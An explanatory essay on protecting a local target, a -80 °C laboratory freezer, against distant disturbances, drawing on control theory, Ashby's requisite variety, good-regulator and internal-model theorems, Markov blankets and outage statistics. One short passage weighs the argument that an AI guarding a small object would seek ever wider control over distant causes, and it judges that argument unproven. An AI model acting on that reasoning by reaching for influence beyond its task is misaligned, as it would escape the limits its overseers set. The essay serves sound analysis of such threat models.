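# Defending a local target against threats that originate far away

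## What it means to protect a small region from distant causes

Protecting a local target, such as a vault, reservoir, server room or intensive-care bed, means keeping one small part of the world in a desired condition while most of what threatens it lies elsewhere. The people who look after these targets control very little of what could go wrong. They have no control over the power stations, the weather or who becomes a burglar. People disagree about how much this matters. Some think a keeper who looks after the walls, doors and cables well enough can leave the rest of the world alone. Others think a place stays safe only while someone also controls the distant things that can reach it. Those things have distant causes of their own, so the list of things to control keeps growing.

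### A freezer at −80 °C

A laboratory freezer that must keep blood and tissue samples near −80 °C is an example of a small region that needs protection. Hospitals and biobanks (stores of biological samples for research) run many such freezers, and their staff have written at length about what goes wrong. Larner College of Medicine's *Ultra Low Freezer Tips, Guidelines, & Procedures* (2026) lists mechanical failures, power interruptions and poor maintenance. *Biobanking and risk assessment* (2021) ranks electricity as the most common problem for samples in cold storage.

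Institutions short of space often put freezers in corridors and basements, where, according to *Roadmap for low-carbon ultra-low temperature storage in biobanking* (2024), heat builds up from the weather outside and from the freezers' own compressors. When staff open the door, warm, damp air gets in and leaves frost behind. Technicians can repair a freezer or make it worse. A thief might want the samples or only the copper in the cable.

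The *protected region* is the inner chamber that holds the samples. The *protector* is whatever keeps the chamber cold, which narrowly means the compressor and its thermostat, and more broadly the laboratory that answers the alarms and pays for repairs. The *target condition* is the set of states that count as success, here temperatures around −80 °C. *Tolerance* is how far the chamber may stray from that condition before the protection has failed.

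Where to set the tolerance is a substantive choice. *Pathology and Biobanking* warns that ice crystals can develop inside samples near −70 °C, so a cautious laboratory might treat −70 °C as its limit. Eppendorf's *what to do first after a freezer alarm* gives about ten hours for one of the company's freezers, two-thirds full and without power, to warm from −80 °C to −50 °C. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the chamber warms at a rate proportional to the gap between the two temperatures. The gap then shrinks from 100 degrees to 70 in ten hours, which implies that it shrinks from 100 to 90 in about three. With a limit of −50 °C the laboratory has most of a night to respond, and with a limit of −70 °C it has an evening. (This is a rough estimate: a real load of samples will not warm so smoothly.)

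A *disturbance* is any influence that pushes the chamber away from its target condition, and its *source* is the thing or person it comes from. The *boundary* is all the places and channels through which outside influences get in. The freezer's boundary consists of its steel walls and door, as well as its power cable, control panel and any network connection. The protector can respond through *local absorption*, which means withstanding or correcting the disturbance at the freezer itself, or through *source control*, which means acting on the source to prevent the disturbance or weaken it at its origin.

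| Source | What reaches the chamber | Local absorption | Source control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Loss of voltage at the socket | Insulation, generator, backup gas cooling | Pressing the utility to strengthen its lines |
| Weather | Heat from a warm room | Insulation, room cooling | None within a laboratory's power |
| Staff | Warm, damp air through the door | Inner doors, spare cooling capacity | Fewer and shorter openings |
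| Technicians | A wrong setting, a botched repair | Separate temperature alarm, second freezer | Training, supervision, choice of contractor |
| Thieves | A forced lock, a cut cable | Locks, guards | Policing and deterrence |

Real biobanks rely heavily on local absorption. *The Evolution of a Large Biobank at Mass General Brigham* (2022) describes a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with more than 1.2 million specimens. Every freezer there has emergency power, the room has two sources of cooling, and guards are in the building around the clock. Alarms go off if the power fails, the temperature rises, or contact with the alarm circuit is lost. *A cervical cancer biorepository for pharmacogenomics research in Zimbabwe* describes a more modest arrangement, with a lockable freezer in an access-controlled laboratory, a technician who inspects it twice a month, and backup power and carbon dioxide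 that take over when the normal supplies fail. All of these measures work at the freezer or inside its building. Source control also appears, but mostly for nearby sources. For example, the *Roadmap* recommends limiting how many times a day staff open the door.

Whether a measure counts as local depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the boundary is the steel cabinet that holds the target, air-conditioning the room is source control, though very close to the target, but if the boundary is the building's outer wall, the same air conditioning is local absorption. No single boundary is correct, but an argument that relies on one has to use the same one throughout.

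### Regions that return and regions that stay put

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a useful way to distinguish a region that something holds in a condition from one that happens to be in it. The essay defines an optimizing system using a small set of *target configurations*, *T*, and a much larger set that contains it, the *basin of attraction*, *B*. The system tends to move into *T* from any starting point in *B*, even if something pushes it off course along the way, as long as the push leaves it in *B*. The definition covers the whole physical system, including whatever does the work and whatever it works on.

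Flint's simplest case is a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone nudges it on the way down. But a barrier across the slope stops it, and it won't roll if someone reshapes it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. This system tolerates many more kinds of interference. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint sees a continuous range of systems between the bare valley and the valley with a capable robot.

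The robot also has weaknesses that the bare valley doesn't. Someone can cut its wires. A single flipped bit in its memory might stop it, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the highest point it can find.

A working freezer fits the definition well. Huang, Nøstvik and colleagues (2023), in *Labelled dataset for Ultra-Low Temperature Freezer to aid dynamic modelling*, collected up to ten years of records from 53 freezers at the Danish National Biobank. Most have a thermostat that switches the compressors on when the chamber gets too warm and off once it is cold enough. A newly plugged-in freezer cools from room temperature the same way, so the basin is much wider than the target. Researchers can also measure the return, because the records mark door openings and, for most of the freezers, give the chamber temperature once a minute.

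The freezer also has the robot's weaknesses. In the repair reports that Huang and colleagues gathered, refrigerant leaks were the most frequent fault, followed by electrical faults and compressor trouble. A changed set point is the exact counterpart of the flipped bit. If a technician changes it from −80 °C to −20 °C, the freezer will hold −20 °C just as steadily and will counteract any drift back towards the −80 °C the samples need. Protecting the chamber therefore also requires protecting the machinery that controls its temperature.

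Flint uses an example from Daniel Filan to distinguish optimizing from merely staying put. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but Flint says it isn't an optimizer of water-in-the-bottle, because the target set and the basin are the same set. The system starts with the water inside and stays that way. If someone moves one water molecule outside, nothing brings it back.

A bottle cap still protects the water inside, even if it fails a definition of protection, so protection includes both the capped bottle and the ball in the valley. An unpowered freezer with its door shut is more like the capped bottle, since its insulation slows the warming but nothing reverses it. The difference matters when disturbances repeat. Suppose the freezer can tolerate 10 degrees of warming and each disturbance adds 3. Insulation alone fails at the fourth disturbance, whereas a freezer that recovers fully between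 disturbances can keep withstanding them.

A freezer can restore its temperature after an excursion, but samples that have thawed stay damaged. If the target condition is "the chamber is at −80 °C", the freezer is an optimizing system. If it is "the samples are usable", the freezer is closer to a bottle cap, because it can prevent damage but not reverse it. A protector with this second kind of target has to keep every excursion too small or too short to cause lasting damage.

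Flint also addresses a problem with treating systems as closed. If any of them is sealed in a chamber for long enough, its power runs out, its materials degrade, and it loses its tendency towards the target. He suggests either assuming an external power source or requiring the tendency to last only until some time *T*. He does not think the problem is very serious, since we say that a regulator keeps a house warm without adding a caveat about the heat death of the universe. That is reasonable for a definition, but for someone looking after a freezer, the power source and the length of time are a large part of the problem.

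AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a deeper criticism in her review of Flint's essay. The review won her a prize from the online forum LessWrong, according to its *2020 Review*. Kosoy pointed out that Flint's definition is essentially that of an attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems, and that it leaves out learning. She describes agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any world in a class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. She argued that a definition without learning groups bacteria and runaway global warming with AI, although they are very different risks and need different solutions.

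The objection matters little for a thermostat, because the engineers knew roughly what sort of room it would be in and built the response in advance. It matters more for disturbances that nobody anticipated. If a thief works out which cable feeds the alarm, the freezer has no response, but the laboratory might find one because its staff can investigate and change the arrangements. Flint's definition is a good test of whether something holds a region in place, but it does not establish how a protector will behave in conditions its designers did not have in mind.

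### Four claims that are easy to run together

Arguments about distant threats tend to slide between these claims:

- Distant causes affect the region.
- Influence over those causes would help the protector.
- Robust protection is impossible without that influence.
- A protector will in fact seek that influence.

Distant causes plainly affect the freezer, as a single power cut shows. Other things being equal, influence over those causes would usually help. For example, a laboratory with a say in which neighbourhoods the utility reconnects first would lose fewer samples. But other things are rarely equal, since lobbying a utility takes time and money that could have gone on a generator.

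The claim that the freezer cannot be protected locally is much stronger. Proving it requires an example of a disturbance that no arrangement at the freezer could absorb, and a long list of outages is not enough. A single local arrangement that copes with a particular disturbance refutes the claim for that disturbance.

Whether a protector will seek influence over distant causes depends on the protector. A thermostat won't seek influence over the power grid, because it has no model of the grid and no means of affecting it. A laboratory manager might, or might decide that the budget has better uses. A protector may need influence over a source and never seek it, so the laboratory's samples, for example, eventually thaw. It may also seek influence it does not need, if that influence takes little effort to gain and is even slightly useful. The argument that an AI guarding one small object would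 expand without limit depends on a claim about what the AI will seek, and evidence that distant causes matter does not establish that claim.

### The locality argument

The case for leaving distant sources alone has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every distant cause acts on the region through the region's boundary.
2. The protector can keep the region within tolerance whatever arrives at the boundary.
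3. Therefore the protector need not control any source.

The premise that distant causes must act through the boundary is close to a truism, provided the boundary is complete. A storm a hundred miles away can warm the samples only indirectly, for example by bringing down a power line, which lowers the voltage at the socket and stops the compressor. If a distant cause seems to bypass the boundary, the most likely explanation is that the boundary as drawn left out a channel, such as the software link through which a manufacturer can change the settings.

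Many different distant causes affect a protected region in only a few ways, which makes the protector's job easier. A laboratory can lose power because of a storm, a blown transformer or an unpaid bill. Its backup generator handles all three in the same way, and nobody at the laboratory has to identify the cause before the generator starts.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the protector can cope, and some notation helps show how much that premise requires. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the chamber at time *t*, *b* the full history of what crosses the boundary, and *u* the protector's actions. If the boundary is complete, and ignoring faults that begin inside the machine, *x*(*t*) depends only on the starting state and on *b* and *u* up to time *t*. The sources affect the chamber only through the histories *b* that they can produce.

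The premise requires a single rule for choosing *u* that keeps *x*(*t*) within tolerance until some end date *H* in every history the world could actually produce. The rule can use only what the protector has observed so far. If such a rule exists, the conclusion follows and the claim of impossibility is false for that region. Source control may still be worth the money, because it may be cheaper than local defense.

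So the argument is valid, and attacking it means finding a history that belongs in the collection but the protector cannot handle. There are several places to look for one.

Some shocks are too large for local protection to handle. *Biobanking and risk assessment* gives 24 hours as an example of how long a backup should be able to hold a freezer's temperature. Such a backup would run out before the fourth day of an outage, and a fire in the building may destroy both the freezer and its generator.

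Interrupted supplies are a different problem, because a thicker wall doesn't help when something the freezer needs from outside fails to arrive. According to Huang and colleagues, a typical freezer of this kind uses up to 20 kWh of electricity a day. Local stocks help for a while, but *Biobanking and risk assessment* notes that backups need servicing too, and that someone has to check the gas levels and plan the replacement of cylinders.

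Unlike weather, an *adaptive attacker* observes the defence and changes the attack in response, choosing whichever crossing the protector has covered worst. Average strength around the boundary then matters much less than strength at the weakest point.

Some people who cross the boundary are *authorised insiders*, meaning occupants, maintainers or owners with legitimate access. A freezer that shut them all out would be useless and soon broken. Rescue also depends on access. Larner College of Medicine typically keeps its emergency backup freezers unlocked, with the key in the lock, and tells users not to take the key away. This makes sense when someone arrives at night with warming samples, but it means that locks cannot prevent every threat from people. In 2020, one laboratory lost a freezer's contents because of someone who was allowed to be there.

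Finally, the *time horizon* *H* is how long the target condition must hold. A full freezer with its door shut needs almost no intervention to stay cold for an afternoon. Over thirty years it needs new batteries, fresh refrigerant, spare parts from a manufacturer that may have closed, and an institution still willing to pay the electricity bill. Lengthening *H* never removes a threat, because anything that could ruin the samples within a week could still do so during a thirty-year plan. The longer plan also has to cover threats that take more than a week to arrive.

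## When local means are enough

The locality argument works whenever the protector has a rule that keeps the region within tolerance no matter what arrives at the boundary. Whether such a rule exists depends largely on how hard outside events can push the region, how hard the protector can push back, and how far the region is allowed to stray. An example where the protector has only one number to keep within tolerance is enough to show how these trade off.

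### A model with one variable

Let *x* be the deviation of a chamber from its ideal temperature, in degrees. The deviation an hour later is

*a·x* + *u* + *w*

where *u* is the protector's correction and *w* is the disturbance. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that remains after an hour if nobody intervenes. The correction can be at most *U* degrees in either direction and the disturbance at most *W*. The chamber counts as protected while its deviation stays within *X* degrees of zero. The protector can read *x* before choosing *u*, but learns *w* only afterwards.

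The figures below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements from a freezer. The model also assumes that the correction never loses power and that the disturbance has a firm upper limit, which random noise often lacks.

After the correction and before the disturbance, the deviation is *ax* + *u*. The disturbance may then move it by *W* in either direction, so for the chamber to end the hour within tolerance in both cases, *ax* + *u* has to be within *X* − *W* of zero. Protection therefore needs *W* ≤ *X*, because if *W* is larger, even a chamber that the protector has just brought exactly to zero can end the hour outside tolerance.

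Now put the chamber at the edge of its tolerance, with *x* = *X*. It drifts back to *aX* unaided, and the correction has to bring it the rest of the way to *X* − *W*. That requires *aX* − *U* ≤ *X* − *W*, which rearranges to

*U* ≥ *W* − (1 − *a*)*X*.

The term (1 − *a*)*X* is the amount by which the chamber corrects itself at the edge of tolerance. Smaller deviations are easier to correct, so if both inequalities hold, a chamber that starts an hour within tolerance also ends it within tolerance. The same reasoning applies to every later hour.

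A cleverer rule would not help a protector who fails these conditions. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) studied the reverse question of how large a disturbance must be before no control law can hold a system in its target set. Their formulas cover systems with many variables. With one variable and *a* below 1, the formulas reduce to *W* > *X* or *W* > (1 − *a*)*X* + *U*, which are exactly the cases the two earlier inequalities exclude.

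With *a* = 0.9 and *X* = 10, the chamber's own return is worth 1 degree an hour at the edge, and there are three regimes:

| Largest disturbance *W* | Correction needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | A steady push raises the deviation towards 8 degrees, where it stops |
| 3 | *U* of at least 2 | At the edge, 10 falls to 9, the correction takes it to 7, and the disturbance returns it to 10 |
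| 12 | No amount is enough | A chamber at exactly zero can reach 12 within the hour |

In the middle regime, even a small shortfall eventually causes failure. Suppose *U* is 1.5 and the disturbance is a constant 3. Even with the correction at full strength from the first hour, a chamber that starts at its ideal temperature leaves its tolerance range during the eleventh hour, so someone who watched it for only a working day would think it was safe.

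In this regime, the protector only has to push the chamber's temperature back towards zero, as far as *U* allows. A thermometer is enough for this, because the protector does not have to know what caused the deviation or remember earlier ones.

The requirement is different when deviations grow by themselves, as a fire or an infection does. If *a* is 1.1, the protector needs *U* ≥ *aW*, which is 3.3 for a disturbance of 3, and a tolerance wider than 3 does not reduce this. Trodden and colleagues found in general that the disturbance that defeats every controller depends on the width of the tolerance when a region returns by itself, but that their long-run bound for an unstable region does not.

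### Warning before the shock

The condition *W* ≤ *X* is needed only because the protector chooses *u* before learning *w*. If the protector learns *w* first, the correction can offset the disturbance as it arrives. The worst case is then a chamber at its edge with a full disturbance pushing outwards, which requires *aX* + *W* − *U* ≤ *X*. The requirement on correcting power is still *U* ≥ *W* − (1 − *a*)*X*, but *W* can now exceed *X*. With warning, a disturbance of 12 is survivable if *U* is 11.

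The protector needs to keep a correction as large as 11 degrees an hour ready only if large disturbances can come hour after hour. An isolated shock requires much less. If the chamber is at its ideal temperature and the protector has an hour's notice of a single push of 12 degrees, a correction of 2 degrees is enough. With three hours' notice, a protector with a *U* of only 1 can manage by cooling the chamber in advance to 1 degree below the ideal and then to 1.9 degrees below. The deviation then reaches 9.3 degrees when the shock arrives.

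In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cybernetics researchers Conant and Ashby (1970) drew the same distinction between regulators that react to errors and regulators that react to causes. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain produces more heat only after the blood has cooled. In a stream of icy air, however, the cow's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin register the cold before it reaches the blood. Conant and Ashby argued that regulation by error always leaves some variation, while regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. In the one-variable model, the remaining variation is *W* itself, which no later correction can prevent.

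Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, measured how much it helps a controller to know the disturbances of the next several steps, as when a car detects the curve of the road ahead or a wind turbine measures approaching gusts. A longer preview enlarges the set of conditions from which the controller can guarantee safety, but for linear systems the remaining possible gain shrinks exponentially as the preview lengthens. Each extra step also requires much more computation.

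Liu and Ozay also proved that a controller with preview, however long, can do no better than one that chooses the disturbance as well as the correction, and it may do much worse. In the one-variable model, a protector who controls the source sets *w* to zero and needs no correcting power, while one who is only warned of a disturbance that could be 12 every hour needs a *U* of 11. A warning can therefore replace control of the source only if the protector has the means to act on it.

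### Four ways to restore protection

Suppose pushes of up to 12 degrees reach the chamber without warning, and the protector has a *U* of 2 and a tolerance of 10. Four kinds of change could restore protection:

- **More correcting power.** This fails here on its own, because the shock lands before the correction. It works when *W* is within *X*, or when there is warning. Anything that makes the chamber return faster by itself, which lowers *a*, also reduces the correction needed.
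- **Better insulation.** A wall that lets through only a quarter of each push turns 12 into 3, and a *U* of 2 is then enough.
- **Wider tolerance.** With a *U* of 2, the tolerance would have to be 100 degrees. For a chamber at −80 °C that means letting it reach room temperature, so this option is open only to someone with very different samples.
- **A smaller disturbance at the wall.** If the push that arrives is 3 instead of 12, the existing correction copes.

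*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) includes a more general version of part of this list: if a controller can keep a system within a set, it can still do so when it has more corrections to choose from or faces fewer disturbances.

Controlling the source can be necessary only when the disturbance reaching the target must be reduced, and even then moving the target may be enough. A laboratory can move a freezer out of a hot corridor without changing the weather. The case for acting on the source begins when moving the target is impractical and the protector has no practical way left to correct for the disturbance, insulate the target or make it more tolerant.

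### Enough different responses

In the one-variable model, every disturbance is a push of some size in one direction. Real disturbances also differ in kind. For example, a generator helps in a power cut but not against a thief. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a protector needs.

Ashby described the problem as a game played using a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. In this invented example, the disturbance warms a chamber by 0 to 5 degrees and the regulator has three settings. Each entry gives the resulting deviation, and the regulator's best choices are in bold.

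| Warming | No extra cooling | Cool by 2 | Cool by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | **0** | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | **0** |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

No outcome appears twice in a column, so the regulator must change columns with each new row to keep the same outcome. It has only three columns, so after three rows it has to accept a second outcome. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes remain, here 6/3 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

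The law follows from counting, so no invention can get round it as long as no outcome repeats within a column. Walls break that condition. If insulation makes a warming of 1 indistinguishable from 0, 3 from 2, and 5 from 4, three settings are enough to produce the same outcome every time. Ashby accounted for this by adding a term, *k*. If each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*).

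He illustrated the range of possible defences with a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces the effect of all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing, without any information about the attacker. The fencer wears no armour and has to watch the opponent, anticipate each thrust and choose a parry to match. Most protectors combine the two approaches. A freezer's insulation works like the shell, while the staff who answer its alarms, like the fencer, have to find out what they are dealing with.

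*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopaedia entry, objects to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety, because buffering reduces variety without matching responses. A bacterium also gets by in a complicated environment with just two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The objection to the slogan is fair, but Ashby's extra term already covers buffering.

A more serious limitation for a protector is that the law deals with the number of different responses, not their strength. A hundred different corrections, all smaller than 2 degrees, will not protect a chamber that needs a correction of 3 degrees. The law also gives no reason to prefer source control. A protector with too few responses can add more, thicken the wall or reduce the number of different disturbances, and only the last of these might involve the sources.

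### Whether the protector needs a model

Several theorems address whether a regulator that has to match its responses to its disturbances must also contain some model of the outside world, but people often overstate what they prove.

The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published for linear systems in 1976, is the most precise of them. If a constant heat leak adds 3 degrees an hour to the chamber with *a* = 0.9, and the correction is half the current deviation, the chamber settles 5 degrees too warm, because the correction is zero when there is no deviation. If the correction also includes a tenth of the running total of past deviations, the total grows until it settles at 30, where it contributes a correction of exactly 3 and the deviation is zero. With zero deviation, the total stays constant, as the leak does, and in this sense the controller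 contains a model of the leak. For a disturbance that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a component with a daily rhythm.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions. A controller must contain a faithful copy of the outside system's dynamics if four conditions hold:

- *Internal stability*: from any starting point, the combined system ends up in a set of states that correspond to the states of the outside system.
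- *Perfect regulation*: all of those states are on target.
- *Error feedback*: the controller receives an outside signal only when the region is off target, and otherwise its next state depends on its present state alone.
- *Detectability*: the outside system's state affects the controller in a way that would eventually reveal it.

*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, suggests handling detectability by treating two outside states as different only if they eventually lead to different behaviour in the controller. Wonham adds that if regulation has to stay perfect when the system's parameters vary, the controller needs error feedback as well as the model.

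The internal model principle describes perfect regulation by a controller with no influence over the source. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) spells out the assumption that the environment is autonomous, which means that its next state depends only on its own present state and not on anything the controller does.

Baltieri and colleagues also show that the conditions are narrow. The conditions fail when a controller works by error feedback against noise and the target includes some margin, because the controller then has to keep reacting even while the region is on target. The one-variable model is an example, and its thermometer rule works without any model of where *w* comes from. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole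 system. Without that assumption, the controller models the whole system, including itself, and not just the environment.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is weaker than its broad title suggests. They define the best regulator as the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, shifting its choices towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses to a state lead to that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one. The simplest optimal regulator thus gives one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models,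 but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Under this definition, a device that merely copies its input to its output counts as a model, however complicated the system is. Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator really must store a model:

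- It makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so that some of it has to be kept for later.
- Keeping information is costly.
- Later information can present enough different problems that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system could matter.

The stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states. A biobank's emergency planner may come close to meeting these conditions. A simple thermostat doesn't, because it acts on the current reading and its task is the same every hour.

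In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if some collection of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the target and the system never leaves that collection once inside. In the one-variable model, the deviations between −10 and 10 form such a collection when *U* is large enough. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as new inputs arrive. The beliefs assigned to each state of the agent are the environment states that can occur alongside it.

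Because the result is so general, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with each clue. They conclude that the theorem gives designers no reason to begin by building a model, the opposite of what Conant and Ashby concluded.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues showed that if an agent can reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps, its choices contain enough information to simulate its environment. They also gave algorithms for extracting a model of the environment from those choices. *General Agents Contain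 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that cannot see everything and to settings with randomness.

These results are stronger than the good regulator theorem, but they apply to general agents, and guarding one freezer is a single goal. People also use "world model" loosely, for learned simulators, video generators and several other things, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). The paper adds that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For a freezer, those could be the usual length of power cuts and little else about the grid.

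If a protector does need a model, it may need information from outside the boundary, such as a weather forecast or the utility's maintenance schedule. Reading the schedule does not allow a laboratory to influence it.

### What feedback gives back

A protector that corrects deviations after they appear cannot reduce all of them. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found the underlying constraint in the 1940s. Consider a disturbance that rises and falls at a steady frequency ω, and let *S*(ω) be the size of the resulting deviation with feedback divided by its size without. A value below 1 means that feedback suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that feedback makes it worse. For a linear controller that is itself stable, acts with at least one step of delay and looks after a region that returns by itself,

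(1/2π) ∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0,

with the integral running over all frequencies from −π to π. (This is the version for systems that move in steps. Bode worked in continuous time.) The logarithm is negative wherever feedback helps, so it has to be positive somewhere else. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises another.

In the chamber with *a* = 0.9, the correction *u* = −0.9*x* cancels everything that remains of the last deviation. This helps against a constant push of 1 degree an hour, where the deviation settles at 10 degrees without correction and at 1 degree with it. But it makes things worse when the push alternates between 1 degree of warming one hour and 1 degree of cooling the next. The chamber then swings by about 0.53 degrees each way without correction and by 1 degree with it, because the correction removes what remains of one push, which would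 have partly offset the next.

If the region is unstable, the total is positive instead of zero, so feedback must amplify more than it suppresses on this logarithmic measure. With *a* = 1.1, the total is ln 1.1, or about 0.095.

The integral limits what better tuning can achieve, but local protection can still be enough. A swing of 1 degree is harmless when the tolerance is 10 degrees, and a protector can often place the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are weak. Insulation and advance warning are useful partly because they work outside the feedback loop. A thicker wall can weaken both slow and fast disturbances without amplifying those at other frequencies.

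### Attempts to define the boundary exactly

All of these results assume that someone has listed everything that reaches the region. The locality argument depends on that list being complete, and some formal definitions of a boundary are attempts to state what completeness means.

A *Markov blanket*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, is a set of variables that separates one part of a probabilistic model from the rest. Once the values in the blanket are known, facts about the outside give no further information about the inside:

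*p*(inside, outside | blanket) = *p*(inside | blanket) × *p*(outside | blanket).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to describe living things, with the senses and muscles forming the boundary between an organism and its environment. This seems to be the premise of the locality argument in mathematical form, since knowing about the distant storm adds nothing once the observer knows the state of the walls and the cable.

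But the state of the blanket at a single moment is not enough. The observer also needs to know either the blanket's history or the earlier state of the inside. Suppose two freezers now have the same wall temperature and the same voltage at the socket, but one lost power for five hours last night. Their samples may be in very different condition, and a report of last night's storm would help someone guess which is which.

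In a 2022 series of essays on boundaries, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch dealt with this by defining the separation from one moment to the next. He divides the world into an interior, which he calls the viscera; an active boundary, through which the system affects its surroundings; a passive boundary, through which the surroundings affect it; and the environment. *Infiltration* is the information the environment's present state gives about the next state of the interior and active boundary, beyond what the system's own present state gives. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards. For a protector, zero infiltration would mean nothing bypasses the passive boundary. Real boundaries leak a little, so Critch's definition allows for degrees of separation.

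Measuring the leak in bits is a problem for protection in particular, because the measure is an average and rare events add very little to it. A boundary can be nearly perfect by this measure and still let through an event that destroys the target. Suppose a hidden maintenance link lets someone outside shut down a freezer, and this happens in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in eleven years. The link adds at most about 0.0002 bits an hour to the leak, even though a single use destroys everything in the freezer.

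Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues have criticised the habit of treating a blanket in a scientist's model as though it were a physical edge in the world. Virgo and colleagues similarly point out that, in regulation, an observer has to choose which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies, and neither choice seems to depend on the system alone. For a freezer, the values of *W* and *U* at the cabinet differ from those at the building's outer wall, so a guarantee for one boundary does not carry over to the other.

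Even an exact boundary ensures only that outside causes must come through it. A freezer's power cable is part of its passive boundary, so a surge can come down the cable and burn out the compressor without any infiltration.

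## Power and other supplies the protector depends on

A protector needs electricity, diesel, refrigerant, spare parts and money for repairs, all of which come from outside, and it stops working without them. It can block disturbances at the boundary without losing anything it needs, but it has to let these supplies in, even when they share a route with a threat. For example, the cable that powers a freezer can also carry a surge into it.

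In the one-variable model, a disturbance adds to *w*, whereas a power cut reduces the available correction, *U*, to zero. If *a* is 0.9 and the tolerance is 10 degrees, a chamber at the edge of its tolerance moves back toward its ideal temperature by 1 degree an hour without correction. A *U* of 2 adds another 2 degrees an hour, which is just enough to hold the chamber within tolerance against a steady push of 3 degrees an hour. Without power, the same push drives a chamber that starts at its ideal temperature out of tolerance in the fourth hour.

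Assuming an external power source, as *The ground of optimization* suggests, would beg the question in the locality argument, because the protector also has to cope with days when no electricity arrives. It needs stored energy to get through those days without controlling the grid.

### How much to store

Suppose, for illustration, that a site has two power cuts a year and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two hours. A cut that has already lasted six hours is then as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. The chance that a cut outlasts *s* hours is e^(−*s*/2), so a site with *s* hours of storage runs out of power 2e^(−*s*/2) times a year on average. With eight hours of storage, it runs out about 0.037 times a year, or once in 27 years. Every further 4.6 hours of storage cuts the rate tenfold, because 2 × ln 10 is about 4.6.

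Now suppose the lengths follow a heavy-tailed power law with exponent 1, so that the chance of a cut lasting more than *s* hours is 0.5/*s*, with a minimum length of half an hour. Half of the cuts end within an hour, so this site is usually better off than the first one. But eight hours of storage leaves 0.125 failures a year, or one every eight years. Reducing failures tenfold takes 80 hours of storage, and reducing them tenfold again takes 800.

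The table adds a power law with exponent 2 and a minimum of one hour, and shows failures per year for each amount of storage:

| Storage | Exponential, mean 2 hours | Power law, exponent 2 | Power law, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 12.6 hours | 0.0037 | 0.013 | 0.079 |
| 24 hours | 0.00001 | 0.0035 | 0.042 |
| 80 hours | Practically zero | 0.0003 | 0.0125 |

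The exponent-2 cuts also have a mean of two hours, and with eight hours of storage they cause slightly fewer failures than the exponential ones. With 24 hours of storage they cause nearly 300 times as many. Neither the average length of a cut nor the performance of a small store is a good guide to how a larger store will perform.

A site's own records may not show which distribution applies either. If cuts arrive independently, the chance of going ten years without one longer than eight hours is 69% under the exponential distribution and 29% under the exponent-1 distribution. Ten years without such a cut therefore favour the thin-tailed exponential distribution by only about 2.4 to 1.

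Records from a whole continent contain more of the rare events. In 2004, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues reported that the sizes of North American blackouts over 15 years had a tail close to a power law, which makes it risky to assume an exponential distribution by default. Their exponent can't be applied to outage durations at a single laboratory, because they measured the size of each blackout across the grid, not how long the power was out at one location.

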